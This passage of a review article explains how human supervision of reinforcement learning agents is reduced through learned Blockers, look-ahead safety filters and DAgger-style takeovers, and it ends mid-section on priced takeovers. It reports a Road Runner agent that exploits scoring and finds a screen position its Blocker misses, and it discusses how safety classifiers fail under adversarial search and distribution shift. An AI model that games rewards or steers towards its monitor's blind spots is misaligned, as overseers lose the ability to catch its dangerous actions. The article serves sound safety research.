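# Reducing human supervision in safe interactive reinforcement learning

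## What does supervising a learning agent involve, and what does it cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Mistakes are harmless when the agent plays a game or runs in a simulator, but some are irreversible when it drives a car, moves a robot arm or operates a computer. The agent is usually protected against such mistakes by a human supervisor, who watches it, blocks or corrects its actions, and answers when it asks for help. The supervisor's time is scarce, and agents need a lot of practice to learn. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives 100 million steps as an amount of training that no person could watch. At one step per second, watching it all would take more than three years without sleep. Research on reducing supervision looks for ways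 to use less of the supervisor's time while keeping the protection.

### How an agent learns from reward

An agent might learn to use a robot arm to put cups on a kitchen shelf while people work nearby. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which consists of the angles of the joints, the opening of the gripper and the position of the cup. It then picks an action, such as a small turn of one joint. The environment, which is the arm and its surroundings, moves to a new state and returns a reward of 1 when a cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions.

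Researchers model this arrangement as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, R gives the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the current state contains all the past information that matters for predicting the next state.

The agent tries to maximise its expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a slight reason to be quick. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.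 An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

At the start, those values are guesses. An arm that always took the highest-valued action could settle on a clumsy grip and never find a better one, so it has to explore. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and ten possible actions, the agent tries every action at least once in a hundred steps on average, even those it already rates as terrible. Designers can shrink ε over time, but early training still includes many random moves.

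### Why trial and error is not enough

Most of the arm's mistakes are just poor actions, such as moving too slowly or setting a cup down crooked, but swinging into the hand of someone at the counter is more serious. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive slowly while it learns, for example, but it may not hit a pedestrian. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a catastrophe as something that cannot be repaired. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. The two definitions mostly cover the same events. In the broad sense, a catastrophe is an outcome that nobody can repair or that the supervisor would never accept.

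Reinforcement learning alone does not prevent the first catastrophe. The Q-value of "swing left" with a hand in the way starts as an arbitrary number, and only experience changes it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model-free agent (one that learns values or a policy directly, without a model that predicts the results of its actions) learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar. A huge penalty in the reward function does not help the first time, because the agent has to incur the penalty to learn about it.

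Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. The agent may miss Heaven if it avoids unknown actions and may end up in Hell if it tries them. Most of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone resets it periodically. That assumption is reasonable for a video game but not for an agent working in a kitchen with people.

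The missing information therefore has to come from outside the agent's trials. Engineers can write safety rules by hand when the dangers are few enough to list. They can also let the agent make its mistakes in simulation, though Saunders and colleagues note that accurate simulation of people is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. A supervisor can cover dangers that nobody wrote down or simulated, if the supervisor recognises them in time.

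### How a person enters the loop

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person influences the agent while it learns, as well as designing the task beforehand. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, distinguishes between demonstrating the task, intervening to prevent a catastrophic action, and evaluating the agent's performance. Interactive reinforcement learning also includes work in which human feedback supplies the reward itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) places all of this under the broader heading of human-in-the-loop learning.

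Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, place a person between the agent and its environment who can alter the states, actions or rewards that pass between them. Their example is a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the person blocks the move, tells the agent it is still on the same square, and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives no sign that a person intervened, and it becomes less likely to try that step again without ever having touched the lava.

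Such a block is an intervention, which is any moment when the supervisor vetoes the agent's action or replaces it with another. If the supervisor keeps control for several steps, the intervention is a takeover. A query is a request from the agent for the supervisor's action, judgment or control.

Much of the work on takeovers comes from imitation learning, a neighbouring field that trains an agent to copy a person's actions. In the simplest case, the agent learns from recorded demonstrations. In interactive imitation learning, the person also takes control while the agent is acting, which provides examples of how to act in situations that the agent's errors cause and the recordings don't cover.

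### Four meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" to describe guarantees of very different strength. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven mathematical versions of safety. Three ideas from these versions matter most for supervised agents, along with a fourth that uses the supervisor as the standard for safety.

One safety requirement is that the agent never takes a catastrophic action, even during training. Formally, P[c(s, a) ≤ ξ] = 1 at every step, where c(s, a) is a safety cost and ξ is the highest acceptable level. Saunders and colleagues use "safe" in this sense.

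**A bounded probability of catastrophe.** Here the chance that an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish) contains an unsafe state must stay below some δ. Even a small δ can allow many catastrophes over a long training run. A robot arm that practises for 1,000 episodes at a 1% risk each will cause ten catastrophes on average, and if the risks are independent, its chance of causing none is about 1 in 23,000.

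The constrained Markov decision process, one of the most popular formulations, maximises expected return while keeping the expected total of the cost c over an episode within a limit ξ. It suits costs that accumulate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. The formulation suits catastrophes less well, because an average doesn't show how the harm is spread across episodes. Suppose the arm incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside the space around a person's body, with a limit of 5 per episode. An arm that stays out of that space in nine episodes of ten and spends 50 steps inside it in the tenth averages 5 per episode, so it meets the limit.

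Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on probability. With a suitable choice of cost, however, the expected-cost limit can imply the probability limit. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that links them: the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 1%. But it also excludes some policies that would have met the probability limit, such as one that enters the danger zone in one episode out of 200 but stays for 50 steps.

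Mestres and colleagues observe that many established methods for constrained problems do not generally guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning, so an agent may use unsafe policies before it learns a safe one. Their method bounds the constraint violation during training with high probability. The bound includes a term for bias in the agent's estimates, and confidence in the bound falls as the number of policy updates grows.

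Plaut and colleagues ask that the agent do nearly as well as the supervisor, whom they call the mentor, would have done from the same starting point. The formal measure of the shortfall is called regret. This standard doesn't require a list of dangers in advance, but if the mentor makes mistakes, the guarantee also allows for similar mistakes by the agent.

The choice among these meanings largely determines how much supervision a designer can remove. Under a ban on all catastrophes, a single catastrophic mistake that no one catches is a failure. A limit on expected cost allows some mistakes, so the designer can use fewer checks.

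### What the supervisor's time goes into

Supervision burden is the total human effort of overseeing an agent. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021), a method for teaching robots through human takeovers, measures it in time as B = L·C + D, where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L is the time one switch takes, and D is the time the person spends in control. Switching takes time because the person has to drop other work, get hold of the controls and understand what is going on. In the paper's example, a person performs twenty actions in total. Ten takeovers of two actions take 20L + 20 time units, because each takeover involves a switch to human control and a switch back. Two takeovers of ten actions take 4L + 20. If a switch takes 30 units, the totals are 620 and 140.

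The formula leaves out the time a supervisor spends watching. This is reasonable when a robot calls the supervisor away from other work, but misleading when someone has to watch continuously. The formula also leaves out answers the supervisor gives without taking control. DAgger, the older algorithm the name comes from, requires the supervisor to give the right action for every state the agent visits, so a run of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 answers and no takeovers. A full account includes watching time, the number and length of interventions, the answers given, and the supervisor's switches of attention.

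An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. The kitchen arm runs for 1,000 steps, and each intervention lasts five. When the supervisor is working elsewhere, reaching the controls takes ten steps and returning to the other work takes another ten.

| Arrangement | Interventions | Steps in control | Steps spent switching | Steps that occupy the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
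| Early agent, supervisor watches throughout | 40 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Improved agent, supervisor watches throughout | 10 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent calls, supervisor works elsewhere | 20 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The improved agent needs 75% fewer interventions but saves the supervisor no time, because all 1,000 steps still need attention. The supervisor now spends 950 of them watching an arm that is doing nothing wrong. When the agent calls for help, the supervisor intervenes twice as often as with the improved agent but spends half as much time supervising. That saving depends entirely on the arm calling for help whenever it should.

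### Who decides when to step in

In human-gated control, the supervisor watches throughout and chooses when to intervene. In agent-gated control, which robotics papers call "robot-gated", the agent decides when to hand over control or ask for help. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, points out that the corrections come from the person in both cases.

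With human gating, supervisors can use everything they know to decide when to intervene, and no automatic danger detector is needed. But they must watch continuously. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) consider this impractical when a few people oversee many robots. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) raises the same objection for robot fleets and counts repeatedly deciding whether to intervene as part of the burden. The supervisor must also judge when to give control back, which means guessing how the robot will behave next.

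Agent gating frees the supervisor between calls, but it relies on the agent to detect danger while it is still learning to recognise it. According to Wan and colleagues, a call has to come early enough to prevent the failure, and calls have to be rare enough to save effort. A call at the moment of contact is useless if the supervisor needs ten seconds to reach the controls. *LazyDAgger*, by Hoque and colleagues, assumes that the robot can pause while it waits, which a kitchen arm can usually do but a car on a motorway cannot. An over-cautious trigger can also displace so much of the agent's own activity that the agent learns little about the limits of its competence, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that improve through practice.

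In a third approach, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on the supervisor's vetoes and used it to block actions in Atari games.

### Effort, safety and speed of learning

Any scheme for saving human effort gives up something else, such as safety or learning. A person who checks every action gives strong protection, but the environment must run slowly enough for a human to react, which slows learning. Practice at full speed with occasional checks produces experience faster but lets more dangerous actions through. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar needs little help but improves very little. For robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) state in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may lower the cost, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

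Interventions also provide training data, because each one can show the agent correct behaviour when it was about to go wrong. Cutting interventions too early can therefore remove examples that would have made later ones unnecessary. A falling intervention count is hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved or the supervisor may have stopped noticing its mistakes.

Human effort may also have shifted to other tasks rather than fallen. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* separates control effort from learning effort (demonstrations, corrections, labels) and assurance effort (audits, calibration, approvals), and notes that takeovers can fall while total oversight increases. When a monitor replaces the person standing by to take over a robot, an engineer may have to maintain that monitor, and the comparison should include the engineer's hours.

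## Can a trained classifier take over from the person who blocks dangerous actions?

In a few hours of watching, a supervisor produces thousands of examples of actions vetoed or let through. These may be enough to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort inputs into categories, to veto the actions the person would have vetoed, so that the person can stop watching. Saunders and colleagues called their version Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL). It worked when the danger was simple, and later researchers have mostly worked on more complex dangers.

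### From vetoes to a Blocker

At each step the agent proposes an action a in state s, and the supervisor sees it before it takes effect. The supervisor lets an acceptable action through. If the action is catastrophic, the supervisor sends a safe action to the environment instead and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty, as in the grid with lava pits. The software stores each pair (s, a) with a label for whether the supervisor blocked the action.

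After some hours, the researchers pause the agent and train a neural network, the Blocker, on the supervisor's labels. Given a state s and an action a, the Blocker estimates the probability that the supervisor would block a in s. If it does well on labelled examples that it was not trained on, it takes over issuing vetoes and penalties from the supervisor. The Blocker stays in place permanently because the agent may go back to a dangerous action at any time.

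The researchers still have to choose a threshold, the output above which the Blocker blocks an action. It should be low, because missing a catastrophe defeats the purpose of the scheme, while blocking a harmless action only makes the robot hesitate, for example an arm working in a kitchen. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then raising it only until the agent can learn its task.

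The Blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks. In Pong, the researchers fixed the replacement as "up". In Space Invaders, the Blocker kept the agent's movement and removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the Blocker accepted its action, and the Blocker always allowed at least one.

The Blocker sits between the agent and the environment, so it doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings. Researchers can use it with a different agent without collecting new labels.

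### Four and a half hours of oversight in three Atari games

An agent's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

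Two of the researchers acted as supervisors for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could react. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001, but that still adds up to 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

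The Pong Blocker also blocked every catastrophe when used with agents it had not been trained on, and those agents still mastered the game. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with several different network designs, on a different learning algorithm, and on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

All of these catastrophes were locally avoidable, meaning a different action just before the event would have prevented it. The Pong paddle, for example, can always move up at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is often a non-local catastrophe, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Driving has both kinds. To prevent a local catastrophe, a supervisor only has to see that it is imminent, which takes no skill at the task, and the Blocker has an equally simple pattern to learn. The Atari results are therefore weak evidence about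 dangers that someone has to foresee well in advance.

### Why a penalty alone did not make the agent safe

Saunders and colleagues tested a baseline that takes less work, in which the agent is expected to learn from heavy penalties after causing a few catastrophes. After an initial period of human blocking, the agent was penalized for catastrophes but not stopped from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could collect in an episode, so it could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading to zero in any of the games.

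The explanation in Pong is catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. ("Catastrophic" here describes the loss of knowledge, not any harm the agent causes.) Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains almost no examples from there. Because the same weights determine its behaviour in every state, updates that improve its play elsewhere can then undo what it learned about the bottom.

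To check this, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent proposed catastrophic actions while the Blocker was running. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
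| Most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Random choice does not appear to be the main cause, because removing it while learning continued raised the rate, which fell only when learning stopped. Long after the learning agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action still fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

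*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described this cycle, in which a self-driving car would periodically have to hit pedestrians to relearn to avoid them. Storing old experience does not solve the problem, because a store of limited size eventually discards the catastrophes, and in an unlimited one they shrink to a negligible share of the training data.

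A second network, the fear model, estimates the probability F(s) that a state s will lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, kept in separate stores so that the safe examples don't crowd out the dangerous ones. The agent's learning target becomes r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and λ sets the weight of the fear penalty. (The usual discount factor is omitted here.) This helps the agent remember its catastrophes, but it still has to cause some first. A Blocker trained on human labels learns instead from catastrophes that a person prevented.

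### How the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker

The Road Runner result of 0.0001 came from a second attempt. With an earlier Blocker, deaths were rare for most of training, but after about 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

The cause was a quirk in the game's scoring. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level. Reinforcement learning agents often discover this exploit, and the Blocker stopped the usual version of it. But the agent eventually moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the others on the screen, which is probably why the Blocker failed to prevent these deaths.

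Saunders and colleagues compare the agent's exploration to a random search for adversarial examples, inputs on which a classifier fails. The agent tries many actions without planning to defeat the Blocker. The Blocker stops most of the deadly ones, but if one gets through and earns reward, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. An error rate measured on ordinary play can therefore greatly understate how often the Blocker will fail, because reward steers the agent towards the cases the Blocker gets wrong.

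The researchers went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so at least part of the problem lay in the supervisors' labels rather than in the novelty of the situation. It is encouraging that such a quick correction helped, but the result also means that a tired supervisor's mistakes can become permanent gaps in the protection.

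### Why a safer agent makes the Blocker more expensive

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time with a simple formula:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time the person needs per observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person reviews for each catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, so C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

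The supervisor could collect examples quickly only because the agent was unskilled. A new Pong agent constantly moves towards the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, but after 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the supervisor had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

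This result makes supervision harder to reduce. Practice in simulation, good demonstrations and faster learning all make an agent safer, but they also leave fewer dangerous examples for training the classifier. The agent still needs a Blocker, because its good behaviour may not last.

The penalties can cause the same trouble during oversight. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and rarely went under the other two, so the supervisor had no chance to label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

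Training a classifier to take over doesn't work when the agent takes too long to reach some of the dangers. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, far more than a person could watch. Faster labelling wouldn't solve this. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person needs at least about 0.1 seconds per observation, and at that speed the careful Pong agent would still require two weeks of non-stop work.

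A set of 120 examples also provides little evidence that a Blocker is reliable. A Blocker that caught all 120 of 120 independent catastrophes could still have a true miss rate of about 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once per 100,000 frames, or 1,000 times in 100 million frames, so a Blocker with that miss rate would let through about 25. The Pong Blocker did well because "near the bottom of the screen" is a very easy concept, and a supervisor can't count on the concept being that easy in other tasks.

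One way to get around the scarcity of failures is to collect them from weaker agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in a simulated humanoid that fell only once in about 110,000 episodes. They trained a failure predictor on data from earlier in the same agent's training, when it fell much more often, and used it to pick difficult starting positions. The median search then took 33 episodes to find a failure. In a driving simulator, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5. They used the predictor for testing rather than for blocking, but it addresses the same shortage of examples. The method relies on the strong agent failing in ways that resemble the weak agent's failures, and the weak agent needs somewhere harmless to fail.

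### Can a model of the environment save labels?

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to get more from each human label by changing the agent that the person watches. Their agent first learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward for each action. A planner generates random action sequences, runs them through the model, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. After 200 episodes, the successful runs serve as examples for a model-free agent, which trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks dangerous actions during the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and a Blocker does so afterwards.

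The tests used two small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid fire in one and water in the other, which is called Island Navigation. The counts below are of catastrophes during training.

| Agent | 4×4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no Blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| With dynamics model, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| With dynamics model and Blocker | 7 | 22 |

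The combination clearly works better than either part, and the learned model alone helps about as much as the Blocker in one world and much more in the other. It is less clear that the model produces a better Blocker. Prakash and colleagues say that the Blocker trained on the planner's behaviour has higher average recall (the share of dangerous actions it catches) than the one trained on a model-free agent's. But across their four training set sizes, from 500 to 2,000 steps, its recall averages 98%, against 98.5% for the other. The main difference is that the planner-trained Blocker vetoes fewer safe actions, which raises its average overall accuracy to 88%, against 69%.

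In Island Navigation, a Blocker's score on held-out examples was evidently a poor guide to how well it prevented catastrophes in use, even in a world of a few dozen squares. With 1,000 steps of human labels, the Blocker trained on the planner's data caught 100% of the dangerous actions in a held-out test, yet the full system still had 22 catastrophes in training. The Blocker trained on model-free data had 96% recall but prevented only about a sixth of the catastrophes.

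### Catastrophes that begin many steps earlier

A Blocker that judges one action at a time cannot prevent a catastrophe once the last chance to avoid it has passed. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses these non-local catastrophes with a method called MBHI, which combines a Blocker with a learned dynamics model to check where the agent is heading before it moves.

At each step MBHI runs the agent's current policy forward in the model for up to ten imagined steps. An ensemble of four Blockers, trained from different starting weights, estimates the danger at each of them. The method averages the estimates across the ensemble and across several copies of the dynamics model, then takes the highest value along the imagined path:

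p = max over steps c of average[B(s_c, a_c, s_c₊₁)]

If p exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over. It searches for a sequence of actions that earns reward while avoiding danger, carries out the first action, and checks again. Other systems use a separately trained recovery policy instead of a planner.

Two versions of PuckWorld, a simple task in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, show why the imagined steps matter. In one version, the puck's brakes can stop it in a single step, so looking one step ahead is enough. In the other, braking from top speed takes about 13 steps, so the method looks ten steps ahead and steers or brakes early. In the remaining tasks, a two-jointed arm has to avoid a bar, and a four-legged walker has to avoid walls or an obstacle.

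Xu and colleagues gave HIRL the same Blocker and planner as MBHI, but no look-ahead. HIRL prevented catastrophes in the version of PuckWorld with strong brakes but failed to protect the agent reliably in the other four tasks. MBHI came close to zero catastrophes in both versions of PuckWorld and also kept them low in the harder tasks. The two methods also differed in their penalties and exploration, so look-ahead may not explain the whole difference. But a one-step check would probably come too late for a puck that needs 13 steps to stop.

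Look-ahead also makes labeling faster. The supervisor only had to mark the obstacle as unsafe, without working out which approaches made a collision unavoidable, and each label took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds in Pong. The researchers also lowered ρ directly by starting some episodes near the obstacle and by withholding penalties so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid it too soon. The oversight phase still took about three hours for PuckWorld and the arm, and about five for the walker. Three hours is around 108,000 labels at 0.1 seconds each.

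Deliberately sending an inexperienced agent towards obstacles is fine in a simulator, but with a real arm the supervisor would have to catch every attempt, which is more demanding than watching an ordinary run. Xu and colleagues suggest using logs of past accidents instead. They also acknowledge that someone has to choose the look-ahead distance for each task, that the Blocker is sensitive to its settings, and that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

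### When the agent meets new situations

Every Blocker in these experiments faces distribution shift, in which the situations it meets stop resembling those it learned from. The person labels actions early in training, while the agent is still clumsy, and the Blocker must then judge a more capable agent in places the earlier one never reached. Saunders and colleagues proposed bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling when this happens.

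In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of layouts and tested them on new ones. Their first test used a 5×5 grid with one goal and one square of lava. After training on 1,000 layouts, a standard agent still walked into lava on new ones. A Blocker, trained here on catastrophes in simulation, reduced these failures. With more than 100 training layouts, however, the agent with the Blocker reached the goal less often than the agent without it, probably because the Blocker vetoed safe actions.

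Kenton and colleagues then moved to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava and can't change course in mid-air. Averaging the decisions of five agents, which had helped in the grid, made no significant difference here. They suspect this is because the danger is non-local, meaning that an action can lead to a fall several steps later. Disagreement among the five agents did help to predict an imminent fall, so it could serve as a signal to call a person. But it predicted falls best one step ahead, which is often too late to prevent them in CoinRun.

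*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes a related approach, in which an agent practises where mistakes are harmless and then carries a catastrophe predictor into a new setting. One test was to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the pole was much longer than in practice, nearly all the methods compared had a catastrophe at every step of adaptation. The agent trained this way kept the pole up for longer but was still far from safe.

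A more recent approach treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) combines a failure classifier with a learned model of the environment, much as MBHI does, and adds an ensemble of predictors. If their predictions of what happens next differ too much, the system counts the outcome as a failure and steers away from it. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with the classifier and model, and 20% when the uncertainty check was added.

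The last improvement had drawbacks. The filter overrode about 38% of the arm's actions instead of 7%, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. Seo and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee zero failures. A 20% failure rate would also be unacceptable if the failures were catastrophic.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest miss rate in this line of work, for a classifier trained to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. With a very low threshold, it missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations, about 0.08%, while rejecting roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Those false alarms hardly mattered because the story generator could write another sentence, whereas a robot arm in mid-movement has fewer alternatives. The classifier also learned from more than 160,000 labelled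 passages, around a tenth of them injurious, compared with 120 catastrophes for Pong. Classifiers that allow or block coding agents' commands work on a similar principle.

Ziegler and colleagues then paid people to search for injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on what they found. Before the retraining, an unaided person needed 20 minutes on average to find a new miss, and afterwards 44 minutes. The misses became harder to find but did not disappear. This matters for a Blocker because a learning agent keeps searching for gaps over millions of steps.

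In a later interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that a full handover to the Blocker might be impossible in many domains. If some situations arise only late in training, either the person has to watch the whole time or a detector has to recognize the new situation and call the person back. The detector then has the same problem as the Blocker. False alarms are tolerable, but any new danger it mistakes for a familiar situation goes unsupervised.

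Recent work on real robots keeps a person available to take over. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect when a robot's attempt is stalling and to correct it using past interventions, which substantially reduced human interventions. Its results suggest that slow, unproductive exploration burdens supervisors more than catastrophic failure does. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also lets the learned system decide when to return control to the robot's policy, but a person can still take over for safety. These systems automate frequent, low-stakes corrections first and leave rare, dangerous situations to a person, whereas HIRL tried to automate the blocking of dangerous actions.

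## How can an agent learn more from each human takeover?

An agent can learn more from a takeover than from a veto, because a takeover also shows what the supervisor would do instead. The methods in this section still require the supervisor to watch throughout training, but they are meant to reduce the number and length of takeovers by having the agent learn more from each one.

### Labels for the states the agent reaches

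*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why copying recorded demonstrations works badly in long tasks. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the recordings cover. Its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε rather than Tε, because a first mistake can take it into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes more. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

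The DAgger algorithm collects labels in the states the agent reaches. It trains a first policy on demonstrations and runs it, and the supervisor labels every state the policy visited with the right action. DAgger then adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. In the early rounds, the supervisor's action can also replace the agent's on a random share of the steps.

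After enough rounds, the best of these policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

where J is the total cost over T steps, π* is the supervisor's policy and ε is now the error rate on the data that DAgger collected. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on. If the supervisor can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain copying. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for catastrophes.

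*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes why DAgger is also awkward for human supervisors. A person who labels a car's states by turning a wheel gets no feedback if the car ignores the wheel. If control switches randomly between the person and the agent, the steering seems to lag, and people change how they drive to compensate. Both effects make the labels worse. A partly trained agent is also in control much of the time.

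HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, leaves the switching to the supervisor:

π(x) = g(x)·π_H(x) + (1 − g(x))·π_N(x)

Here π_H is the human's policy and π_N is the agent's. The gate g(x) is 1 when the supervisor considers state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds only the supervisor's actions during takeovers to the training data, so every label comes from a person in full control of the car.

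Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. In the test on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the policy trained only on recordings collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to show much, but the learning curves in simulation were consistent with them.

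An agent can learn about risk from the timing of a takeover, in addition to learning from the actions that follow. In one study, researchers trained an agent made of several networks and measured its doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the later takeovers. In simulation, the trained agent had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started from states above it.

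HG-DAgger still depends on a supervisor who can recognise danger and react quickly. It also discards everything the agent does on its own and trains the agent only to copy the supervisor. Reinforcement learning can use the agent's own experience as well, but then the designer has to decide what value to assign to a takeover.

### Putting a price on takeovers

One option is to limit takeovers explicitly. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, did this with a method called EGPO. In most of their experiments, the supervisor was a driving policy they had trained beforehand, which took over whenever it gave the agent's action a probability below a threshold η. The agent faces a constrained Markov decision process in which the steps under the supervisor's control are the cost:

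maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ C

where cₜ is 1 if the supervisor is in control at step t and 0 otherwise, and C is the limit per episode. The algorithm converts the limit into a price λ and maximises the return minus λ(Σ γᵗ cₜ − C). It raises λ when takeovers exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below.

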